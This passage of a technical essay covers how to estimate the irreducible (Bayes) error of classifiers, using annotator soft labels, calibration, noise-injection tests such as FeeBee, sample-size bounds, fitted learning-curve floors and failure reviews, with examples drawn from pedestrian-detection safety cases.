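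Ishida and colleagues collected the Fashion-MNIST votes themselves, about 67 for each of 10,000 test images. Their uncorrected estimate of the limit was 3.48% for separating tops, dresses and coats from everything else, and the network's error rate against randomly drawn votes was 3.85%. On these figures, nine tenths of the network's errors are irreducible. But the votes came from online workers who earned 6 or 8 cents for labelling a batch of ten images, and half of the batches took 78 seconds or less. Some of the disagreement probably came from haste, which makes a worker's answer harder to predict regardless of how clearly the image shows a coat.

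ChaosNLI is a collection of language-inference questions with 100 labels each. Ushio and colleagues used about 4,600 of these questions. Nobody knows the true limit for them, so the team compared the calibration methods by adding noise to the labels. Isotonic calibration came second on all three parts of the collection.

Both groups also studied papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The soft label is the reviewers' average score, weighted by their stated confidence, and the hard label is the final decision to accept or reject. Ishida and colleagues calibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. Ushio and colleagues later extended the data to 32,829 papers from 2017 to 2025.

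The hard labels record what the conference decided, and no one knows which papers were good. The data therefore can't support their description of the result as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. The estimate is better understood as the lowest error rate for predicting the decision from the average score. Someone who also read the reviews might well predict the decision more accurately. A car developer could make the same mistake by estimating the limit for a single confidence score and attributing it to the whole camera image.

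### Unequal costs and many classes

Soft labels can also show which kinds of mistake are unavoidable. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2024), in *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier*, estimate how often the most accurate classifier raises a false alarm on negative cases and, by symmetry, how often it misses positive ones. In the smudge task, that classifier has an overall error rate of 6.1%, but it raises a false alarm for 8.5% of images without a pedestrian and misses the pedestrian in 1.7% of images with one.

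If the developer has agreed costs, the same averaging can estimate the cost-weighted Bayes error. Sharma and colleagues prove that this estimate converges on the right value even when the decision threshold must also be estimated from the data. They use one part of the sample to estimate the threshold and the other to estimate the cost.

Unequal penalties for errors require many more annotators, however. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and an image has a 1% probability of showing a pedestrian. The best answer is "pedestrian", with an average penalty of 0.99. With 50 independent annotators, there is a 61% chance that none of them chooses "pedestrian", which makes the estimated penalty zero. The expected estimate is about 0.4, less than half the true value. Fifty votes, though plenty for a decision threshold of one half, are very few for the 1% threshold in this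 example.

An earlier paper by Jeong, Cardone and Dytso extends the direct estimator to more than two classes. Having few annotators is a bigger problem than with two classes, because the largest share of votes tends to far exceed the largest class probability. If ten classes are equally likely, the best classifier is wrong 90% of the time, but three labels per image give an average estimate of that error rate of only 57%.

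Some image datasets with many classes don't fit the definition because many of their images show several of the listed classes at once. Ishida and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for this reason. If a photograph contains a pedestrian and a cyclist, annotators can split evenly between the two labels even though both are right. Treating that split as irreducible error would excuse a detector that missed one of them. Asking annotators about each class separately avoids this problem.

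### Emotion labels

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tested these estimates on GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 short texts with an average of only 3.4 annotators each. The target in this task is the annotators' answers themselves. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a widely available classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, and Inoshita asked how much of that error was irreducible.

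Inoshita divided each text's annotators into two groups to avoid using the same votes twice. The method used one group's votes to estimate the limit and the other's to measure the classifier's error rate. With three annotators, this means two votes for the limit and one for the error rate. The result depended greatly on how the method treated the votes.

| Treatment of the votes | Share of the error that is irreducible |
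|---|---|
| Vote shares after removing estimated annotator noise | 38% |
| Vote shares as they are | 52% |
| Estimates that correct for having few votes | 90% to 103% |

About 24 of the classifier's 38.8 points of error are fixable at the top of the table, and none are at the bottom. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier's error was below the limit, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimate is too high or that information has leaked between the groups.

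Vote shares from two people underestimate the ambiguity, as the example with η = 0.7 shows. Corrections for small numbers of votes compensate by using patterns across the whole dataset or by assuming in advance how votes are likely to split. With so few votes per text, those assumptions strongly affect the estimate. Removing noise means estimating how often each annotator answers at random, which requires records of who labelled what. This lowers the estimate based on plain vote shares but can raise the corrected ones.

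The only claim Inoshita accepts under every treatment is that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. Even this claim depends on the noise model, which accounts for random answers but not for mistakes that annotators share. For a safety case, 33% would be the figure to use, since the other two thirds would still be treated as possibly fixable.

The estimates still varied widely when Inoshita simplified the task by treating each of the 28 labels as a separate yes-or-no question. The direct estimator gave an average Bayes error of 2.7%, a corrected estimate gave 3.7%, and an estimator designed for very small samples gave 11.2%. The share of a classifier's error that appeared irreducible also varied widely in data on offensive language and irony. For irony, it ranged from 36% to 67%, and Inoshita estimated that annotators answered at random about a quarter of the time.

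The share also depends on the classifier. Across five models with error rates from 38.2% to 52.6%, the same estimate of the limit equaled between 73% and 101% of the error. Four of the models, including a larger one, had similar error rates, and Inoshita infers that more capacity doesn't help. The evidence for this is weak because the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and it did worst. Developers should report the reducible error in percentage points and give the range across estimators.

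### Shared mistakes and language models as annotators

Adding annotators reduces chance variation but not the mistakes they share. If the instructions tell everyone to ignore people behind glass, 50 annotators will all ignore them, and the votes will show no ambiguity. The two-label bounds and the direct estimator will then both give low estimates of the Bayes error. If the test labels contain the same mistake, a model that ignores people behind glass will also appear to be correct.

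Shared mistakes can raise the estimate too. Blurred screens or a badly worded question may make all annotators unsure about images that a model can classify easily, as the shrunken photographs did in CIFAR-10H. Measuring agreement among annotators won't reveal either problem, but comparing a sample of their votes with trusted labels can.

Getting 50 answers from one language model instead of from annotators costs little, but the answers all come from the same training and share the same systematic errors. The split among them reflects the model's uncertainty and the randomness setting used to generate them. Raising that setting makes the answers vary more, which raises the estimated Bayes error even though the images are the same. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

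Some evidence also suggests that language models are better at choosing labels than at judging how uncertain those labels are. Inoshita cites earlier evidence from work on emotions, and Ushio and colleagues call producing high-quality soft labels with language models an unsolved problem. Their calibration method can correct a consistently overconfident model because it only needs the scores to be in the right order, but it can't separate a pedestrian from an empty road if the model gives both the same score. If a developer uses a language model for labeling, its answers for each image should count as a single score, and the trusted labels should come from another source.

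## Testing whether an estimate can be trusted

If each image in a dataset has only one label, no test can prove that an estimate of the Bayes error is right. For example, suppose two tasks each have a trillion equally likely images. In the first, every label is a fresh coin toss, so the Bayes error is 50%. In the second, a single coin toss permanently fixed each image's label before any data was collected, so every image has one correct answer and the Bayes error is zero. A developer who collects 10,000 images from either task has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing the same image twice. Without a repeat, both datasets look like 10,000 coin tosses, and no calculation can determine which task either one came from.

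A method that gives a lower bound above zero for the first task will give one just as often for the second, where that bound is false. More generally, any dataset in which no image recurs could have come from a task with no ambiguity. Methods that use one label per image avoid this problem by assuming smoothness, meaning that similar images have similar class probabilities. That assumption excludes the second task, where the labels of similar images are unrelated. Methods that use repeated labels don't need the assumption, because two people can disagree about the same image.

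### What the theorem rules out

Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) turned this problem into a theorem in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*. Take any method that estimates the Bayes error L* from n independent labelled examples, and call its estimate φₙ. Take any positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that converge to zero, however slowly. Then there is a task, with whole numbers as inputs and two classes, for which

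E|φₙ − L*| ≥ aₙ for infinitely many n

For example, let aₙ be 1 divided by the number of digits in n. Then aₙ is still 7.7 percentage points when n is a trillion. For every method, there is a task on which its average error keeps returning to aₙ or higher as the dataset grows.

The theorem allows estimates to converge. Some methods eventually reach the Bayes error on every task, but nobody can say in advance how much data that will take. The difficulty arises even though each input here is a single whole number, so it isn't caused by having thousands of pixels. According to *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003), the class probabilities in the proof are all 0, ½ or 1, the same values used in the two coin-toss tasks.

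Training a better model doesn't avoid the problem. Devroye (1982) proved in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* that the error rate of any learning method can approach the Bayes error arbitrarily slowly. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) add that for every method and sample size, there is a task with zero Bayes error on which the method's average error exceeds a fixed constant. A model may therefore be stuck at a high error rate even though the task has no ambiguity.

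Guarantees become possible if class probabilities are assumed to vary smoothly with the input. Devroye and colleagues assume that the class probabilities of two inputs differ by at most a constant K times the distance between the inputs. When the labels are 0 and 1, they estimate half of r, the rate at which two independent labels of the same input disagree. With five or more features, the error of their nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/d), where d is the number of features. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) makes a similar assumption, citing the 1999 theorem as the reason, and estimates the Bayes error itself with an error that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4).

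A developer would need to know K to turn the first of these rates into a margin in percentage points, but can't learn it from the data. If two nearly identical images have different labels, the images may be ambiguous, or the class probability may change sharply between them. An assessor should therefore ask why the developer believes the task is smooth. The checks below can expose a bad estimate, but passing them all doesn't prove an estimate is good.

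### Comparing the estimate with the best model

The easiest check is whether the best known model has a lower error rate than the supposed limit, as it did when the limit was estimated from the raw votes in CIFAR-10H.

Comparing a model's error rate with the estimated Bayes error requires test images that were not used to train or choose the model. These images need the same kind of labels and the same operating conditions as those used for the estimate. The test set also needs to be large enough, because on a small sample any classifier's measured error rate can fall below the Bayes error by chance. If the estimated Bayes error is 5.0% and the model's error rate is 4.5%, chance could easily explain the difference with 1,000 test images but not with 10,000, provided that the estimate is precise.

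Passing this check is very weak evidence that an estimate can be trusted. Ushio and colleagues point out that a useless estimator that always returns the same number would pass, as long as that number lies between zero and the best model's error rate. The check is also weakest where it matters most for a safety case, because an estimate just below the model's error rate passes even though it makes nearly all the remaining failures look unavoidable.

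### Testing on synthetic data

On synthetic data the true Bayes error is known, so developers can measure how far an estimate is from it. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* does this for two equally common classes in four arrangements:

- one bell-shaped cluster for each class
- three clusters against two, interleaved along a line
- three clusters against a hollow sphere
- a bull's-eye, with one class in the centre and on an outer sphere and the other on a sphere in between

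The curved shapes imitate sensor data from faulty machines, where readings can spread along an arc as a fault develops. For each combination of arrangement, number of features and sample size, the researchers ran about 2,500 simulations with Bayes errors spread evenly from 1% to 49%. They calculated each true Bayes error from about a million simulated points.

Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall. The table shows the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the central 95% of errors for the best general-purpose method in each case. Each class had 2,500 examples.

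| Arrangement | 2 features | 4 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster each | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Three clusters against two | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Three clusters against a sphere | 2.6 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Bull's-eye | 2.6 | 4.8 | 12.1 |

To get a range of less than 5 points for all four arrangements, the researchers needed at least 1,000 examples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. In the bull's-eye with ten features, one estimate in 40 was at least 5.8 points too high, even with 2,500 examples per class.

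These figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers picked the best method in each case by comparing the estimates with the true value. With few features, the best was usually the error rate of the neighbours' vote, which is meant as an upper bound. With more features, it was often the lower bound or the midpoint between the two bounds. A developer with real data has no true value to compare against, and so doesn't know which to use.

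A range of 5 points is also too wide for most safety cases. If a detector has an error rate of 2%, the Bayes error must be between 0% and 2%, and an estimate that could be off by several points doesn't narrow that range. Some methods are more accurate when the Bayes error is small, so developers should simulate the values they expect instead of relying on averages over values from 1% to 49%.

Kernel density estimates deteriorated fastest as the number of features grew. For three clusters against two, with 2,500 examples per class and the most accurate of five bandwidths, their typical error was 1.6 points with two features, 7.9 with four and 27 with six.

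The simulations also show that more data can make an estimate more consistent without making it more accurate. The paper's new kernel method did much better than the old one when there were many features. But with two features, its typical error grew from 4.6 to 5.7 points as the sample increased from 500 to 2,500 examples per class, because the estimates were settling on the wrong value. Close agreement between repeated runs is therefore not evidence that an estimate is right. The bias is also hard to correct, because it changes with the arrangement, the number of features and the sample size.

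A developer using this check should build synthetic data that resembles the real data as closely as possible and run the whole procedure on it, including any embedding. For a safety case, the most important result is how far the estimates exceeded the true value. The check's weakness is that the real data may have a shape nobody thought to simulate.

### Adding label noise to real data

The FeeBee framework by Renggli and colleagues tests Bayes error estimators on real data for which the true Bayes error is unknown. It adds a known amount of label noise and checks whether the estimate rises as much as it should.

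For each example, with probability ρ, FeeBee replaces the label with one drawn at random from all C classes. The probability of class c given the input x becomes

(1 − ρ) p(c | x) + ρ/C

Every class gains the same amount, ρ/C, so the most probable class stays the same and the best classifier gives the same answers as before. It is wrong at the old rate B on the labels that FeeBee left alone, and at the rate 1 − 1/C on the random ones. The new Bayes error is therefore

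(1 − ρ)B + ρ(1 − 1/C)

With ten classes and half the labels randomised, a Bayes error of 2% becomes 1% + 45%, or 46%.

Nobody knows the Bayes error on the original labels, B, but it must lie between zero and the error rate of the best known model. If there are ten classes and that model's error rate is 3%, the Bayes error must be between 45% and 46.5% after randomising half the labels, and between 81% and 81.3% after randomising 90% of them. FeeBee repeats the estimate at 11 noise levels and adds up how far it falls outside the permitted range. It then scales the total so that random guessing scores about 1. A score of 0.1 means the estimate was outside the range by an average of 4.5 percentage points with ten classes, or 2.5 with two.

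Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on three image datasets and three collections of text reviews. The table gives the scores for their lower bounds, with a separate row for a leave-one-out version of the neighbour vote. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Estimator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB | SST2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of several neighbours | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
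| The same, leave-one-out | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.34 | – |
| Single neighbour | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Spanning tree | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.44 | – |
| Disagreeing pairs of neighbours | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 | – |
| Class shares among neighbours | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 | – | 0.42 | – |
| Neighbour error extrapolated to unlimited data | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | – |
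| Kernel densities | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

One of the two neighbour votes had the best (lowest) score, or tied for it, on every dataset. Even the best score on SST2, 0.29, means the estimates were outside the permitted range by about 7 points on average. These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the embedding and settings that gave each method its lowest score on each dataset.

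The total score doesn't show the direction of the error. For the neighbour votes, the single neighbour and the spanning tree, most of the penalty came from estimates above the permitted range, which is the dangerous direction in a safety case. On CIFAR-10, with the same embedding throughout, a single neighbour scored 0.05, all of it from overestimates. Nine neighbours scored 0.16, only 0.01 of it from overestimates. FeeBee ranks the single neighbour higher because its total is lower, but an assessor should prefer the nine. Developers should report the penalties for overestimates and underestimates separately.

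Developers can also use FeeBee to check whether their rule for choosing settings is sensible. Snoopy, for example, chooses the embedding that gives the lowest estimate on the original labels. For the single-neighbour and spanning-tree methods, this rule gave FeeBee scores within 0.01 of the best available. For the other methods it could do much worse, raising the score by 0.69 for kernel densities on CIFAR-100.

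### What the noise test misses

The test needs a strong reference model. On the five-class Yelp reviews, the best known model had an error rate of 27.8%, so the permitted range was very wide. The neighbour vote got a perfect score of 0.00 there, although its estimates visibly failed to follow the rising Bayes error. With no reference model, even random guessing would incur no penalty for overestimating. When the reference was strong, as on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, changing its error rate by up to a quarter made almost no difference to the results.

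The test misses some biases even with a strong reference. The permitted range narrows as the noise increases, so the test should eventually detect an estimator that is always one point too high, as Ushio and colleagues explain. But it won't detect a bias that shrinks at the same rate as the range.

Information lost in an embedding causes this kind of bias. Suppose the Bayes error for ten classes is 2%, the embedding raises it to 3%, and the best model also has an error rate of 3%. The formula for added noise applies to the embedded images too, so with half the labels randomised their Bayes error is 46.5%. That is the highest value the permitted range allows, and the same is true at every other noise level. An estimator that measured the Bayes error of the embedded images perfectly would therefore score zero, and the developer would conclude that none of the model's errors were fixable, when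 in fact a third of them are.

The test can likewise miss mistakes that all the annotators share, because it adds its noise to whatever labels the dataset already has.

Random label noise is also only one kind of ambiguity. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* contrasts "noisy labels", where wrong labels are scattered throughout a class, with "noisy edges", where two classes blend at the boundary. Both can produce the same Bayes error, but an estimator may handle one better than the other. FeeBee adds noisy labels, but pedestrians who fade into the dark are closer to noisy edges.

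Renggli and colleagues mention adding different amounts of noise to day and night images, but they didn't test it. For the detector in the earlier table of driving conditions, the Bayes error was 0.2% by day, 5% by night and 0.68% overall. Randomising half of the night labels would raise the error to 27.5% by night and 2.93% overall. An estimator that tracked noise well by day but poorly at night would fail this version of the test.

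### Using the noise test on soft labels

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* uses FeeBee to compare ten ways of correcting annotators' vote shares. Here are the ranks of four of them, where 1 is best.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SNLI | MNLI | AbductiveNLI | ICLR reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
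| Isotonic calibration | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Histogram, 10 groups | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Beta calibration | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, had a slightly better average rank than isotonic calibration, the method with a theoretical guarantee. The researchers can't yet explain why, since Platt scaling assumes unbounded scores, but the vote shares lie between 0 and 1. Histograms did well with ten groups but usually worse with 50 or 100. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, did badly on most datasets.

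The ranking doesn't show whether the vote shares put the images in the right order. A wrong order causes an overestimate, but this shrinks in step with the permitted range, as the overestimate from a poor embedding does, so the ranking may not penalize it. A better way to find this fault is to compare the trusted labels of dark and bright images that have the same vote share.

In 2026, Ushio and colleagues extended FeeBee to the balanced error rate and the AUC. Their version replaces some labels with random ones that are positive with probability β. If β equals the share of positives in the data, and ν is the share of labels replaced, the optimal balanced error rate b becomes

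(1 − ν)b + ν/2

The value of β affected which estimator scored better. The researchers compared two formulas for the optimal balanced error rate that are both right on average when the soft labels are exact, so the one with less random scatter should score better. With β at one half, as in the original FeeBee, the formula with more scatter scored better on five of six datasets. When the researchers averaged the scores over nine values of β, it scored better on only one dataset. A developer could therefore make an estimator look better by choosing β after seeing the results, and should set β beforehand.

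### How many images an estimate needs

An estimate can pass all these checks and still be too imprecise. Consider the best case, where the developer has exact soft labels for a random sample, and each image contributes its smaller class probability to the average. The 95% margin given earlier for this estimate comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers. Turned round, it gives the number of images that guarantees a margin of ε:

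n = ln 40 / (8ε²)

A margin of 0.1 percentage points requires about 461,000 independent images, and a margin of 0.01 points requires 46 million. A camera recording 30 frames per second captures 461,000 frames in a little over four hours, but consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent images.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the images are perfectly clear and the other half are coin tosses. Most tasks vary less than that. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance of the contributions, σ², into account:

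n = ln 40 × (2σ² + ε/3) / ε²

In the smudge task from the first section, σ² is 0.013, so Bernstein's inequality reduces the number of images needed for a margin of 0.1 points from 461,000 to about 98,000. In the worst case, σ² is 0.0625 and the inequality gives no reduction.

The developer can bound σ² without knowing it exactly. No contribution exceeds one half, so σ² is at most B(½ − B), where B is the Bayes error. If a model has an error rate of 0.1%, B is at most 0.1% and σ² is at most 0.0005. A margin of 0.01 percentage points then takes about 380,000 images instead of 46 million. Variance-based bounds therefore help most when the Bayes error is known to be small. Measuring the model's 0.1% error rate to the same margin takes about as many additional images, unless the developer can use the same images for both estimates.

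The saving in images can be even larger for the AUC when positives are rare. Ushio and colleagues found that Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)√n), where θ is the share of positives, while a Bernstein-type inequality gives one proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)n). At 1% positives, the second expression is about a tenth of the first, so the Bernstein-type bound needs roughly a hundredth as many images for the same margin, ignoring the constants in the two bounds.

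All these numbers are for exact class probabilities. Estimating those probabilities from a few annotators' votes adds error. With only one label per image, the problem of smoothness returns, and no number of images is guaranteed to solve it.

Even a very precise overall estimate can miss a rare danger. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a crossing in such strong glare that a pedestrian is equally likely to be there or not. These images add only 0.0005 percentage points to the Bayes error, a twentieth of the 0.01-point margin that took up to 46 million images to achieve. A sample of 461,000 would contain about five of them. The overall estimate would be almost the same if the glare images were clear and every miss in them were fixable.

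To call misses in glare unavoidable, a developer has to estimate the limit for glare alone. With exact class probabilities, about 185 glare images give a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 4,600 give a margin of 1 point. Finding 185 by chance would take about 18 million ordinary images, so the developer would have to search its recordings for glare or stage the scenes. Staged scenes need the same mix of glare, distance and clothing as real road scenes, or the estimate will apply to a different task.

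## Finding the errors that further work can remove

A developer doesn't need to estimate the Bayes error to show that some failures are fixable. The evidence can come from a better model, from experiments on the existing one, or from examining the failures one at a time.

### Comparing models on the same images

In the first section, a rival model's lower error rate suggested that some of a model's errors were reducible. But each model was tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, so chance could have explained the difference. Testing both models on the same images is much more sensitive, because the images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out.

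Suppose the old model is wrong on 81 of 1,000 shared images and the new one on 65. Both fail on 61 images, the old model alone on 20, and the new model alone on 4. If the models were equally good, each of those 24 separate failures would be equally likely to come from either model. By this calculation, known as McNemar's test, a split as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur about once in 650 tries, so the improvement is almost certainly real. If the old model alone had failed on 60 images and the new model alone on 44, the error rates would be the same, but a split that uneven would occur about one time in seven.

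A new model proves that some of the old model's errors were fixable only if it makes fewer errors overall. If each of 100 images is equally likely to show a person or a post, two models that always give opposite answers will each be right about 50 times. Each corrects all of the other's failures, yet neither is better. A failure that a new model happens to correct may therefore still be irreducible.

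Wrong labels can hide a model's improvement. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) compared two large models on about 20,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The newer model, Greedy Soups, corrected 209 mistakes of the older one, ViT-3B, but apparently made 170 new ones, a difference that chance could almost explain. A panel then checked 198 previously unreviewed answers from Greedy Soups and found that 92 were correct or concerned images with faulty labels. That left at most 106 new mistakes against 209 corrections, a difference far too large to put down to chance.

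A person can also stand in for the better model, provided they see only what the model received. If people reliably spot a pedestrian the model missed in the same camera frame, the frame contained enough information.

Reusing a test set can make a model seem better than it is. Suppose a team tries 100 models that all have a true error rate of 8.1%, and tests each on the same 1,000 images. If the models' errors are unrelated, the lowest measured error rate will be about 5.9% by luck, an apparent improvement of more than 2 percentage points. The team can avoid this by choosing the model on one set of images and then testing it once on another set that nobody has used.

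The training set may also contain some of the test images. Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in its training set. Such leaks normally raise a model's test accuracy, but every one of these copies had a different label in the training set, so the model was trained to give the wrong answer. When the researchers removed the copies and retrained a ResNet-50, an older type of network, its accuracy on the leaked images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. To avoid similar leaks in driving data, all the frames from one drive should go into the same set, either training or test.

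### Changing one thing at a time

A better model shows that errors are reducible but not what caused them. To find the cause, a developer can change one part of the system and retrain.

| Change | What a lower error rate suggests |
|---|---|
| More examples of the same kind | Estimation error |
| A larger or different architecture, same data | Approximation error |
| Different training settings, same architecture and data | Estimation error from poor training |

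In practice, the other settings may need adjusting after each change. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes on the same 200 million tokens (word fragments). The standard settings didn't suit the larger models, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and it looked as if larger models had no further benefit. Once the researchers retuned the settings for each size, and raised the penalty on large weights to about 30 times the usual level, every increase in size improved the results.

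More data can also fail to help at first. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained 28 types of model on up to 265 datasets, mostly tables, and measured how error changed with the number of training examples. About 14% of the resulting error curves departed significantly from steady, gradually slowing improvement, ranging from 1.5% for decision trees to 28% for a simple neural network. Some curves rose to a peak before falling again, and others dropped suddenly after a long flat stretch. A team that doubles its data and sees no gain may have stopped just before a drop, or it may need data from somewhere else, as in Young's example of places A and B.

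### Fitting a floor to the learning curve

A learning curve plots the error rate against the number of training examples, n. Developers often fit it with the formula

error = floor + a·n^(−b)

and read the floor as the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a detector's error rate is 8% with 10,000 examples, 5% with 40,000 and 3.5% with 160,000. The first fourfold increase in data removed 3 points and the second removed 1.5. If the gains keep halving, all the later ones add up to another 1.5 points, so the floor is 2%.

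The estimated floor is sensitive to small errors in the readings. If the last reading had been 0.2 points lower, at 3.3%, the floor would be about 1.1%, and 0.2 points is roughly one standard error for a test set of 10,000 images. Moving the last reading by two standard errors in either direction puts the floor anywhere from zero to 3.2%, even if the other two readings are exact. The fit also can't show that the formula is wrong, because the formula has three unknowns and the curve therefore passes exactly through all three readings whatever they are. A fourth reading at 640,000 examples would help, because the original curve predicts 2.75% there and the curve fitted with 3.3% predicts 2.3%.

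The floor includes approximation error as well as the Bayes error, however precisely it is measured. More data doesn't remove approximation error, so the curve levels off at the lowest error this type of model can reach. For the brightness cutoff in the first section, that is 8.1%, while the Bayes error is 6.1%. The floor also depends on where the training examples come from. If they all come from daytime drives, the curve for night images levels off at whatever error a model trained on daytime images can achieve.

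### The history of "irreducible loss"

Language-model researchers have fitted similar floors to a different measure, the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the text, a measure of its unpredictability. A model can lower its loss by giving better probabilities without changing any of its answers, so entropy isn't interchangeable with the Bayes error.

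*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted a constant called the "irreducible loss" for each kind of data. The paper interprets it as an estimate of the data's entropy, under assumptions about what happens with unlimited data and computing power. A 2022 paper on the language model Chinchilla then popularised the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. Its published value for E was 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours in a chart and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early. For a model with a loss of 1.90, the reducible part is 0.21 with the first floor and 0.08 with the second.

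The estimated floor also depends on the formula used to fit the curve. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) obtained a floor near zero with one formula and a much larger one with Chinchilla's. Leaving out the floor distorts the rest of the curve. For six Pythia models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that omitting it changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, showed that curves which fit the same training runs well can give very different predictions. For four published sets of training runs, they searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the one found by the standard procedure, and extended them to 300 times the largest amount of computing used. The curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, but a better search wouldn't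 remove it all, since two curves within 1% of the best possible fit on synthetic data still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm finds the whole set of nearly optimal curves, and a developer could use it to report a range of floors instead of a single one.

Kim and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that a fitted floor depends on the training method. They estimated a floor of 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size trained on 200 million tokens. With the same tokens, averaging the outputs of unlimited numbers of 300-million-parameter models gave an estimated floor of 3.34, and retuning those models lowered it to 3.27. An average of three models already beat 3.43, the estimated floor for a single model. All three floors are for a fixed amount of data, so they include estimation error that more text would remove.

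Recent work still relies on extrapolated floors. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses 0.593 bits per byte of text as its working estimate of the floor, while the best model it measured reached 0.638. Only 0.638 is a safe upper bound on the floor, because a model has achieved it. The paper repeats its analysis with both values, which is also good practice for a safety case.

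### Reviewing failures one at a time

Curves and comparisons describe averages, so people have to look at individual failures to find out which are fixable. NHTSA's crash-by-crash questions to Tesla require this kind of review.

A review can work as follows:

1. Collect all the failures, or a random sample of them, along with a random sample of the model's successes.
2. Show several reviewers exactly what the model received, without the label or the model's answer. Record each person's answer before any discussion.
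3. Show them everything else known about the scene, such as later frames and lidar, and ask them to agree on what was there. Allow "unclear" as an answer.
4. Sort each failure using the table below.

| What the reviewers find | Category | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The extra evidence contradicts the label | Wrong label | Correct the label and score the model again |
| They recognised the object from the model's input | Model defect | Better data, a better model or better training can fix it |
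| They didn't, but other data available at that moment settles it | Missing information | A different input can fix it |
| Nothing available at that moment settles it | Ambiguous input | Possibly irreducible |

The last category is only "possibly" irreducible because the model may not have given the best possible answer, as with the smudges in the first section, and the reviewers may have missed something that a model could use. Vasudevan and colleagues' two models were right on 97.4% and 98.4% of a sample of ImageNet images of animals and other organisms, compared with 95.4% for the best human labeller.

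*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes missing information from ambiguity. It divides the loss floor into a part that added context can remove and a "subjective" part that remains. If the subjective part alone is too large for the intended use, the paper advises redefining the task so that the machine no longer handles that part.

Reviewing some of the model's successes as well as its failures prevents a one-sided correction. If reviewers check only the failures, relabelling can only lower the error rate, because nobody looks at the images where the model matched a wrong label. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their audit. Their reviewers also saw the model's answer and its confidence, which may have made them more willing to accept that answer.

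That audit started with 676 apparent mistakes by ViT-3B. Five reviewers discussed every new answer on which they didn't all agree, and sometimes searched the web for evidence. In one case they identified a yellow car as a taxi by working out the city from a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis. They concluded that 298 of the 676 were correct answers, unclear cases or images with faulty labels. They rated about 40% of the other 378 as "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. A developer who had blamed all 676 on noisy labels would have been right about fewer than half of them, and would have dismissed about 150 major mistakes.

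Many of the major mistakes proved fixable with later models. The researchers collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. A fine-tuned version of CoCa, which was not used to select the images, classified 42 of them correctly. These successes are better evidence that errors can be fixed than successes on coin-toss images, because the reviewers had judged the right answers to be clear.

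Looking up similar training images can suggest why a model made a mistake. ViT-3B mistook a hammer for a shovel in one photograph, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. More pictures of hammers outdoors might fix that mistake. Cleaning up a few classes wouldn't have fixed most of the other mistakes, because most confused pairs of classes occurred only once or twice.

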